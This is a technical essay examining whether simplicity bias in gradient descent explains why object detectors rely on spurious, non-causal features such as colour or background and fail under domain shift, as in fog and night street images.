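# Simplicity bias in gradient descent and spurious correlations in object detectors

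## How detectors are trained and tested, and the argument about simple features

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Detectors do well on images like those in their training set but often much worse on images from other conditions. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest of several features that predict the right answer. According to this explanation, the simplest features in detection data are often the wrong ones, such as the colour of a vehicle or the road under it.

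In *G-NAS*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on street images from sunny days and tested them on foggy ones. In the fog, a standard detector reported a car, with high confidence, where there was only a large white block. A Grad-CAM map, which is a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction, highlighted the white area. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to blocks of colour occurring together with cars in the daytime training images, which led the network to learn the block instead of the car. They may well be right, but the heat map doesn't show whether the detector relied on the block's whiteness, outline or position, and they do not count how often white blocks and cars occur together in the training images.

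### Boxes, overlap and mAP

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If the two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5. Under the rules of PASCAL VOC, a long-standing detection benchmark whose metric Wu and colleagues use, a detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class is above 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error.

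To score a detector, the evaluator sorts all detections of each class in the test set by confidence and works down the list. At each rank, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over recall levels from 0 to 1, using at each level the highest precision achieved at that recall or higher. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

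For example, a detector might return five car boxes on a test set with four cars. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, wrong, right, right, and wrong. Precision is 1 for the first quarter of recall, 0.75 for the next two quarters, and 0 for the last quarter, because the detector never finds the fourth car. The AP is therefore 0.625. If both wrong boxes had ranked last, it would have been 0.75. A false car lowers AP more the higher it ranks, so a confident mistake like the white block in the fog lowers it a lot.

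Papers usually give mAP as a percentage. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of a current detector on COCO, a large benchmark that is stricter because it averages over several IoU thresholds. A missed car, a false detection of a car and a loose box around a real car all lower mAP, so a drop in mAP alone doesn't show which feature failed.

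### Inside Faster R-CNN

All the methods that Wu and colleagues compare build on Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a detector with a backbone, a region proposal network, a classification head and a box regression head.

The backbone is a convolutional network that turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. Wu and colleagues start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Ren and colleagues report that, with one common backbone, each position in the next stage depends on a region of the image 228 pixels across, so the description of a small car also includes much of the road around it.

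The region proposal network slides over this map and, at each position, uses nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, and so about 21,600 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for whether it contains an object and four numbers that shift and stretch it to fit the object. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, or if it has the highest IoU of any anchor with a true box. It counts as background if its IoU is below 0.3 for every true box. The remaining anchors have no effect on training.

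The proposals then go to the two heads, which follow the design in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, a pooling step converts the part of the feature map under it to a fixed size, such as 7 by 7 cells. The classification head then computes a probability for each object class and for an extra "background" class. The box regression head outputs four corrections to the proposal's position and size for each object class. Finally, non-maximum suppression deletes near-duplicate boxes.

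Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a single proposal, Girshick uses

L = −log p + λB

where p is the probability that the classification head gives to the true class, B is the error of the box, and λ is a balancing factor, which Girshick sets to 1. For each of the four box numbers, B adds half the squared error if the error is below 1, and the absolute error minus one half if it is larger, so that a wildly wrong box does not swamp everything else. For background proposals B drops out, since there is no true box to compare with. The region proposal network has a loss of the same form, with "object" and "not object" as its only classes.

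The classification head learns what counts as background from the proposals it trains on. Girshick takes a quarter of these from proposals that overlap an object with an IoU of at least 0.5. The rest serve as background examples and have an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, so each one still partly overlaps an object. The head therefore never trains on a plain white wall that overlaps no object as an example of background, although the region proposal network can.

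One-stage detectors, such as the one in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes for the whole image in a single pass. Transformer detectors began with *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020). They output a fixed number of predictions and can use the whole image for each one. Training pairs each labeled object with exactly one prediction.

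### Gradient descent, logits and cross-entropy

What a network computes depends on its weights, which often number in the many millions. Gradient descent sets these weights. For each one, the training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step usually uses only a small batch of images, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Wu and colleagues go through their training set twelve times this way.

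The last layer of the classification head gives each class a raw score. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines the logits as these outputs before normalisation. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for background become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The term −log p in Girshick's loss is the cross-entropy loss, which is zero when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If the region in the example shows a car, the loss is 0.41.

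*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. In the example, the gradient for the car logit is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, so the next step raises the car logit. Each feature is multiplied by a weight before it contributes to the logit. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives the gradient for such a weight as the prediction minus the label, times the value of the feature.

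Because of this product, a feature with large values that consistently points to the right class gains weight quickly. But all the features in an example share the same error term. Suppose the car logit rises from 2 to 5 while the other two stay the same. The probability of "car" is now 0.98, the error has shrunk to about 0.02, and the update to each feature's weight is roughly a fourteenth of what it was, even for features that contributed nothing to the rise. This shrinkage is the starting point for gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the training signal for the others. The formula describes only the last layer. In a deep network the features also change during training, which makes the analysis harder.

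### Test images from the same domain and from a new one

The makers of a dataset usually set aside some of their images for testing. These come from the same domain as the training images, meaning that they were taken under the same conditions. If cars and white blocks appear together in the training images, they also appear together in the test images, so relying on that link doesn't lower a detector's test score. Only testing on images from another domain can expose this reliance.

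Wu and colleagues use a benchmark with five domains of street scenes. They train detectors on 19,395 images from sunny days and test them on another 8,313 sunny images. They use the other four domains (daytime fog, clear night, rain at dusk and rain at night) only for testing. A plain Faster R-CNN scores 51.1 mAP on the sunny test images, 31.9 in the fog and 14.5 in the rain at night.

Accuracy clearly falls in fog and darkness, but the comparison can't establish why. Fog hides edges and darkness removes detail, so even a detector that used only the shape of cars would lose accuracy. The foggy images also come from different source datasets than the sunny ones, so they may differ in more than weather.

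### The argument

The simplicity explanation is a proposal about what breaks and why. It has four premises:

1. Detection data contain non-causal features that predict the labels. A feature is non-causal if it could change while the right label stayed the same, as the road under a car could.
2. These features are often simpler than the causal ones, the properties of the object that make the label correct.
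3. Gradient descent takes the simpler feature and leaves the rest under-learned.
4. In a new domain, the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label changes.

The conclusion is that detectors fail on new data because simplicity bias has made them rely on features that no longer correlate with the objects.

Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that gradient descent leaves a network's parameters "biased to learn from the easy-to-learn features". In their view, most such features have no causal link to the label, and they give the background in detection data as an example. They propose a training method to counter the bias. Other papers make similar arguments. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) attributes poor results in unseen domains to features such as background and colour that happen to coincide with the labels.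 *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), which discusses deep networks in general, argues that gradient descent causes simplicity bias by favouring whatever is easier to optimise.

The claim that detectors rely on colour or on context, which is everything in the image outside the object, is separate from the claim that they do so because of simplicity bias. Suppose a detector uses the road to find cars, and in the new domain the cars stand on grass. The detector will do badly whatever led it to use the road. The road may have been easy to learn, or nearly every car in the training images may have stood on one. In the second case, the road was good evidence of a car, and a learner without a simplicity bias would have used it too. Swapping the road for grass in a test image can show that the detector relies on the road, but not why it does.

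The idea comes from work done between about 2017 and 2021 on image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites much of this work, including papers on classifiers' bias toward texture over shape, on spectral bias (the tendency to fit smooth, slowly varying functions before detailed ones) and on gradient starvation. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites Shah and colleagues (2020) for simplicity bias and Geirhos and colleagues (2020) for shortcut learning, the reliance on easy but non-causal patterns that results from this bias. Wu and colleagues support their claim about gradient descent with three works from 2018 to 2021, none of them about object detectors. These cover the theory of very wide networks, learning features that stay predictive across environments, and gradient starvation.

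## What makes an image feature non-causal or a correlation spurious

The standard test of whether an image feature is causal is an intervention, which changes that feature, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the correct label changes. The road under a car is non-causal because changing it doesn't change the label, while the shape of the car's body is causal because reshaping it into a bus's body does.

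*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) splits this test in two. A feature is a sufficient cause of a label if adding it to an image that lacks it would produce the label. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", but grass is not. A feature is a necessary cause if removing it would remove the label. Single parts of an object often fail both tests, since a car without wheels is still a car and wheels alone do not make one. Wheels, windows and body together do make a car, so "shape is causal" has to refer to a group of features, not to every detail of the outline.

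A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a non-causal feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Pasture predicts cows well in both, but the strength of the link varies by country, and the link fails for cows on a sandy beach.

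*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways in which spurious correlations between a feature and a label arise. In confounding, a common cause influences both the feature and the label. For example, a port brings both trucks and stacks of containers into a picture. In selection, the way people collect the data creates the correlation. For example, a camera on the roof of a car records cars on roads but misses those in barns and fields.

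### Why a non-causal feature can be the better predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with three quantities:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, a cause of Y, and X₂, an effect of Y. Changing X₂ would not change Y. The best linear predictor using both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, these are 0.09 and 0.91, so the predictor relies almost entirely on the non-causal feature. Within that domain, its mean squared error is 0.91, against 10 for a predictor that uses only X₁. But its weights change with σ², and its prediction becomes absurd if someone sets X₂ to a million. The predictor that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in every domain.

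The predictor uses X₂ because X₂ is the more accurate cue. A preference for simple features has no effect here, since both features are single numbers and the method is ordinary least squares.

### The back-door adjustment

Repainting vehicles or moving them around is rarely practical, but it is sometimes possible to calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary data. The back-door adjustment formula, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, does this for a confounder z:

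P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. The formula weights the probability of Y at each value of z by P(z), how common that value is overall. The ordinary probability P(Y | X) weights it by P(z | X) instead, how common that value is among cases with that X.

Suppose half the vehicles in a dataset are at a port, where 80% of them are trucks, and half are in a town, where 10% are. Within each place, white vehicles are as likely to be trucks as other vehicles. But 90% of the white vehicles are at the port, so the share of trucks among white vehicles is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The back-door formula instead weights each place by its share of all vehicles, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. This equals the share of trucks among all vehicles, as it should, because painting a vehicle white does not make it a truck.

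It does so only if z covers every common cause of X and Y and somebody has measured it. For street images, that would mean recording the place, time, weather and whatever else affects both which objects are in the picture and how the picture looks.

### The object in the world and the annotator's pixels

So far "the right label" has meant what is really there, but in an annotated dataset the label is what a person wrote down after looking at the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in an invented dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. One student reports Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, meaning that it infers a cause from its effect, because the digit the writer had in mind produced the pixels. The other replies that most image datasets contain human annotations, so the pixels produced the label. Both accept that some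 labels do not come from the picture, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents the two views of digit recognition as opposing.

If pixels cause labels, and annotators everywhere follow the same rules, the link between picture and label should be stable, and ordinary training should work well given enough varied data. If objects cause pixels, the link can shift even without a misleading background. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that in this anticausal case, usually no single predictor is best in every domain, because label frequencies change. For example, if a blurred outline fits a bus and a truck equally well, the right probability for "truck" is 0.8 where trucks outnumber buses four to one, but 0.5 where the two are equally common.

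The two readings can also differ on which features are causal. An annotator who labels a few grey pixels far down a road "car" because of the road might label the same pixels "boat" on a river. The road is causal if "cause" means the pixels that the annotator used, but non-causal if it means the object in the world, because the road doesn't determine what the object is. The second reading suits the argument about detectors better, since what matters on a street is whether a car is there. But the training loss compares the detector's output with the annotation, so using the road as the annotator did lowers the detector's loss.

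### Hard cases

A boat on a trailer is still a boat, so the water around a boat is non-causal. But the water also hides part of the hull, which makes it hard to separate the object cleanly from its context. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" only if, given the context, the part of the input that the context does not influence contains all the remaining information about the label. The water affects which part of the hull is visible, so if the visible part adds further information about the label, the association between boats and water is not purely spurious.

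How much a non-causal feature helps a detector depends on what the detector has to tell apart. The road can help it tell a car from a patch of sky, but hardly from a truck, bus or bicycle, since these are also found on roads.

Context can also be causal. *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, tests on the same five weather domains as Wu and colleagues, with seven classes that include both "person" and "rider". If the bicycle is removed, the right label for the person on it changes from "rider" to "person", even though the bicycle is a separate object with its own box. A rule that only the pixels inside the box may count would get the "rider" class wrong.

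The colour of a white truck is a non-causal feature inside the bounding box. A repainted truck is still a truck, but removing the background would not remove the colour. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* lists white trucks and buses and black cars as examples of such correlations in street data. Whether colour is causal also depends on the list of classes, because colour determines the label when a detector has to distinguish red traffic lights from green ones.

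The same paper reports that in Cityscapes, a set of street images, vehicles are mostly near the centre of the frame and pedestrians near the edges. A pedestrian in the middle of the road is still a pedestrian, so position is non-causal for the class, but it is causal for the bounding box because moving the pedestrian changes the correct coordinates. A whole-image classifier could discard position altogether, while a detector needs it to predict the box and should not use it to predict the class.

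Context is hardest to classify as causal or spurious when an object is partly hidden. If only a strip of a car's roof shows above a hedge, the surrounding street does not affect what the object is, but without it even a person might not recognise the car. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) describes a similar problem in text. Some features that researchers call spurious are irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name in a film review. Others are necessary for the prediction but not sufficient, because they affect the label in combination with the rest of the sentence. Removing the second kind from a network's representation significantly hurt its performance. Similarly, a detector that used no context would probably miss some partly hidden cars.

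### Context that is non-causal, useful and stable

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give an example from outside computer vision. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense of "non-causal". But the correlation is also a stable fact of nature, and someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light at night.

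Water around boats is a non-causal feature that will keep helping detectors find boats in most harbours, but not in a boatyard. Whether a detector should use it depends on where people will use the detector. Veitch and colleagues similarly argue that, for text, the analyst has to judge in each application whether a dependency is spurious.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of link. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) separates stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, from unstable ones, and notes that minimising the average error leads a predictor to use any feature that is informative on average. Liu and colleagues found that their constraints against non-causal features lowered the score on the sunny home domain from 60.4 to 58.6 mAP, which they attribute to losing knowledge specific to that domain but useful there.

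Most of the literature uses "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang went through 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found only 12 with a causal definition. The others mostly judged a correlation by its consequences or by what the researchers expected of the model:

| What makes a correlation acceptable | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|
| It carries over to new data | 126 |
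| It is relevant to the task | 104 |
| It does no harm | 80 |
| A human would use it | 53 |

Bell and Wang object to the common assumption that the background of an image is irrelevant. Their example is an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", in which an angler holds up a fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a class for the fish but none for the angler. Detection datasets often have a class for people, so the angler would count as an object there.

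These differences in wording affect the argument about detectors. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) lists names that papers use for non-causal factors, including "non-stable features", "domain-dependent factors" and "spurious features". If "non-causal" means "unstable across domains", then the fourth premise, that the correlation changes in new domains, is true by definition. Under the definition by intervention, it is a factual claim that must be measured for each feature and each pair of domains. For example, the correlation may change for the colour of trucks but not for the road under cars.

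### Fog, darkness and noise

A spurious correlation misleads a detector even though the evidence about the object is still in the image. If a clearly visible car is on a lawn, a detector that ignores the background is unaffected. Fog and darkness, by contrast, remove the evidence itself. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define the new conditions a predictor should handle, including only interventions that do not destroy too much information about the target.

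In practice the two effects can occur together. When fog hides the outline of a car, only a pale patch on a road may remain, so a detector may rely more on context than it would in clear weather. Researchers can separate the effects by changing the background of a clear image, or by blurring the object and leaving the background unchanged.

Another experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues shows that random noise behaves differently. They labelled images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A network that uses only the digit's shape can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set.

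A network trained on grey copies of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, so the noise lowered its accuracy by about the same amount in both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the coloured images scored 87.4% in training but only 17.1% in the test, because it relied on the colour link. Here too, colour was the more accurate cue in the training data.

Noise can also produce a correlation by chance. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between moon phase and air pollution that appears in one sample but not in a new one. New test images from the same domain are enough to expose such a coincidence, but not a correlation that comes from confounding or selection.

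### Working definitions in the detection literature

Making a detector use causal features requires a rule for identifying them that a program can apply to millions of numbers. Papers on this problem use different rules, some of which contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph in which an image consists of a scene and a set of objects. The objects' distinctive attributes, such as shape, determine the causal features, which determine the label. The scene and other attributes, such as colour and viewpoint, determine the non-causal features. An ideal network would compute the same features no matter how the scene and these other attributes changed.

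This is close to the definition by intervention, but in training Liu and colleagues can only enforce it for changes they know how to make. They blur the objects and backgrounds, shift their colours, turn them grey or erase parts of them. They also randomise some frequencies in the image. None of these changes replaces a road with grass. A blurred grey road is still a flat strip under a car, so a detector could meet most of the requirement and still use the road to detect the car.

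Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-view Adversarial Discriminator*, whose method is known as MAD, define causal features by their relation to the training domains:

causal features ⊂ features common to all domains

non-causal features ⊃ features private to one domain

So every feature that is private to one domain counts as non-causal, and some common features, such as illumination and background, may also be non-causal. The intervention test sometimes gives a different answer. If only one of the training cities has trams, the shape of a tram is private to that city, but it still determines the label "tram". Xu and colleagues checked whether features from an earlier method still contained information about the domain by training a stronger network to predict the domain from them. It predicted the domain better than the original network did. This is good evidence that the features still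 depended on the domain, but it does not show which of them could change without changing the correct label.

MAD also uses a rule about frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe slow changes across the picture, such as overall brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Following earlier work on which frequencies differ between domains, Xu and colleagues treat very low and very high frequencies as mostly non-causal and the middle as mostly causal. Their filter is

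M = exp(−(u² + v²)/2R_H²) − exp(−(u² + v²)/2R_L²)

where u and v give the position in the frequency spectrum and R_L and R_H set the lower and upper cut-off. M is close to 0 at both extremes and larger in between. According to their text, MAD randomises the extremes and keeps the middle. The formula they print for the new image does the reverse: it multiplies the part that the filter passes by a random factor and leaves the rest alone. This may be a slip in the notation. But Liu and colleagues, who base their own frequency step on this one, print a formula of the same form, which would randomise the very band that Xu and colleagues call causal.

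*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* introduces Cauvis, a method that adds trainable inputs, or prompts, to a large pretrained network. The main text associates causal features with high frequencies, such as the contours of objects, and uses a filter that keeps only those frequencies. An appendix describes high frequencies as spurious texture and sensor noise, and proposes to weaken them and keep the low ones. The main text therefore contradicts both the appendix and, for very high frequencies, MAD. I doubt that any choice of band could match the definition by intervention, because a sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, and both the contour of a car and the grain of the asphalt have fine detail.

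Cauvis also uses a criterion based on attention, the step in which a network decides how much each part of its input should draw on each other part. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of attention weights into patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value. Cauvis explicitly assumes that the strongest patterns are causal and the weak ones are spurious noise. This assumption fits badly with the problem the method is meant to solve. If a detector has learned to find trucks by their white colour, colour should be among the strongest patterns, and the rule would count it as causal.

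The paper also argues that its attention step amounts to a back-door adjustment, with each prompt standing for one value of the confounder z. But the attention weights depend on the image, and the appendix interprets them as P(z | X). With those weights, the sum gives the ordinary P(Y | X), which was 0.73 in the white-vehicle example, instead of the adjusted 0.45. The two do agree if z is independent of X, as the appendix adds, but then z is not a confounder and there is nothing to adjust for. The appendix also offers a second condition, that training makes the prompts capture P(z), but this would need evidence that the weights stop depending on the image.

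He and Zhang (2024) use a different rule in *Learning Causal Features for Incremental Object Detection*, which aims to help a detector keep its old abilities when it learns new classes. They describe "data-bias" features as ones that help lower the training loss without a reliable relation to the label. However, to find these features, they train part of the network to pick out those that maximize the detection loss. A road that predicts cars in the training images would lower the loss, so this procedure would tend to leave it among the causal features.

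None of these papers tests its division between causal and non-causal features by intervening on those features. They report mAP, and some add heat maps, but a method can raise mAP in fog for reasons unrelated to its definition of "causal". Cauvis describes its experiment with white trucks as preliminary, and the experiment varies the link between colour and class, not the frequencies or the singular values. A fairly simple way to test the frequency rules directly would be to combine the low frequencies of a truck image with the high frequencies of a bus image and ask people which vehicle they see.

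## What it means for a feature to be simple, and whether non-causal features are simpler

The second premise of the argument is that non-causal features are often simpler than causal ones. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity, because an intervention can show that a truck's colour is non-causal but not that colour is simpler than shape. Researchers use at least five such measures, which sometimes rank the same features in opposite orders.

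### Five measures

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier switches from one class to the other. A feature is simpler if the boundary needs fewer pieces to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a single cut-off on colour classifies nearly all the animals correctly but gets polar bears wrong. Shape would be almost perfect, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

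Another measure of simplicity is the frequency of the function that a network has to learn. A function, like an image, can be written as a sum of waves. Between 0 and 1, sin(2πx) completes one cycle and sin(20πx) completes ten. Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained networks on sums of such waves and found that they fitted the low-frequency waves first. By this measure, a feature is simple if the correct output changes slowly as the input changes. The filters of MAD and Cauvis select a different kind of frequency, that of patterns within an image. The grain of asphalt has a high frequency within the image, but a network's output could still rise slowly as the grain became stronger.

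Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe the trained network instead of the feature. In their definition, a network f that takes d input numbers shows simplicity bias if it depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs. A projection matrix P keeps those k directions, and P⊥ keeps everything else. The definition has three conditions:

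- k is much smaller than d.
- f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁) for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ from the data.
- A separate model trained only on P⊥x still reaches high accuracy.

The network's output barely changes when the part of the input outside the k directions comes from another image, even though that part contains enough information to predict the label. Morwani and colleagues report this pattern in networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

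The description length of a rule is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Take a network with seven inputs and one output, all of them either 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a table of 128 zeros and ones describes any rule. "Copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses to almost nothing. A table filled in by coin flips hardly compresses at all. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) argued that a network with random weights computes a rule f with a probability P(f) of at most about

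2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the description length, and a and b are constants. Any single rule with a long description must therefore be very improbable even before training starts. Mingard and colleagues built on this to explain why trained networks do well on new data from the same domain.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictiveness from its availability. Predictiveness is how well the feature alone indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, which depends on factors such as its size in the image. Suppose a badge ten pixels wide indicates the right label in 95% of images, and the background colour does so in 90%. The badge is more predictive, but the background colour is probably more available. Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately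 in constructed data and found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with even one hidden layer relied on the more available feature more than its predictiveness justified.

### The slab experiments

Shah and colleagues built datasets with features of known complexity. Each example has 50 numbers and a positive or negative label. A "linear" number lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut-off separates the two labels. A "k-slab" number has a range with k separate stretches that alternate between the labels, so separating them takes k − 1 cut-offs. The dataset LMS-5 has one linear number and 49 5-slabs, and MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly. Before training, the researchers rotate the data at random so that no feature matches a single network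 input.

To find out which features a trained network uses, they scramble one group of features at a time. For each test example, they replace a feature's value with its value in a randomly drawn example, so the feature keeps its usual range but loses its connection to the label. They then compute the AUC, which they define as the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1.0 if the network ranks every positive example above every negative one, and 0.5 if it guesses at random between two equally common classes.

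On both datasets, scrambling the simplest feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 complex features at once left it at 1.0. Shah and colleagues found this in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Scrambling the complex features also hardly changed the logits, so the networks were about as confident when those 49 features no longer matched the one they used. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a single simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

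Networks ignored the 5-slabs in LMS-5, but in MS-(5,7) they used only the 5-slab. In these experiments, then, whether networks used a feature depended on whether a simpler one was present, not on a fixed limit on complexity.

In the least-squares example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the predictor relied on the non-causal quantity because it was more accurate. That cannot explain these results, because all the features in LMS-5 are equally accurate. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the simple feature was less accurate than the others. They gave 10% of examples a linear number drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, so that the best cut-off was right only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab was still right every time. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% once the linear number was scrambled. On the training data they scored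 98.4% to 99.9%, which is more than the linear number alone allows. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a slab that would have classified them all correctly.

Shah and colleagues also prove a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. Each data point has one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the 3-slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the total number of features, and the network already classifies almost perfectly.

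Each image in the last dataset has a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 below. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Four common convolutional networks learned to classify these images from the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

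This experiment isolates the effect of simplicity less well than the slab experiments, because the simpler cue was also more accurate: the digit gave 100% accuracy and the photograph 95.4%. Shah and colleagues also do not count the linear pieces for either half of the image. They treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear number because it is intuitively easier.

All these datasets are constructed, and they differ from street images. Their features come in separate blocks, and all but the noisy linear one predict the label almost perfectly. In a photograph of a truck, colour and outline occupy the same pixels, and neither predicts the label perfectly. The experiments therefore support the third premise, that networks take the simpler feature, but only under conditions chosen to make the effect visible. They don't test the second premise. Shah and colleagues "hypothesize that spurious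 features are *simple*" but don't measure this on natural images.

### Where the measures disagree

On the slab data, linear pieces and frequency usually rank features the same way, since a feature with more slabs switches label more often. But frequency also depends on spacing. Suppose one feature is −0.01 for negative examples and 0.01 for positive ones, while another is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or 1 for positive ones. The first is simpler by Shah's count because it needs one cut-off rather than two. The second is simpler by smoothness, because a function that goes from −1 to 1 between the classes needs a slope of only 2 for the second feature and 100 for the first.

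Shah and colleagues report that their theorem holds even when the linear number has a much narrower gap between the classes than the slab, which suggests that the number of pieces can matter more than the slope. Morwani and colleagues prove a more general theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. If a single input is linearly separable and the inputs are independent given the label, then under some technical conditions training ends with a network that uses only that input. However, the theorem assumes a gap of at least 2 between the classes on the linear input, and the gap on the others is at most 1. The number of pieces and the slope both favour the linear input, so the theorem doesn't show which of them is responsible.

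Counting the input directions a feature depends on gives another answer. Each slab feature in LMS-5 depends on one direction, as the linear feature does, so all 50 features are equally simple by this measure. Description length can also differ from frequency. A very short program can compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd), but parity has the highest possible frequency because its value changes whenever any input bit flips.

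Different measures of simplicity also rank image features differently. A striped texture whose stripes can start anywhere averages to plain grey over all starting points, so no linear function of the pixels can put every striped patch on one side of a cut-off and a grey patch on the other. By Shah's count, stripes are therefore not the simplest kind of feature. But their description is short, needing only a width, an angle and two shades. A convolutional network also finds them easily, because it applies the same small filter at every position and can add up the responses.

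Shape can be simple or complex too. A zero and a one centred in a small image differ in a few predictable pixels, so a linear classifier separates them well. The simple feature in the MNIST and CIFAR experiment was the shape of a digit. The outline of a truck seen from any angle and at any distance is much harder to capture.

Which is simpler, colour or background, depends on whether "simple" refers to the boundary or to availability. A white truck of 64 by 64 pixels covers 1% of a 640 by 640 image. If the truck's position is known, a single brightness threshold detects the white. Recognising the rest of the image as a road, a harbour or a car park takes a more complicated boundary, because each of these can look very different. Colour is therefore simpler when measured by the number of pieces in the boundary, but the background covers far more of the image and may be more available.

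### Simplicity without circularity

Suppose a detector learns the road before it learns the shape of the car, and a researcher concludes that the road must be simpler. The claim that gradient descent learns the simpler feature first is then true by definition. Simplicity can't explain why the detector learned the road first, because that order is the only evidence that the road is simpler. The researcher has to establish which feature is simpler without relying on which one the network learned first.

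| Measure | Does it avoid the circle? |
|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Yes, the data alone determine them |
| Frequency | Yes for the function to be learned, no for the function a trained network has learned |
| Few directions | No, since it describes a trained network |
| Description length | Yes, but it depends on the programming language, and researchers can only estimate it |
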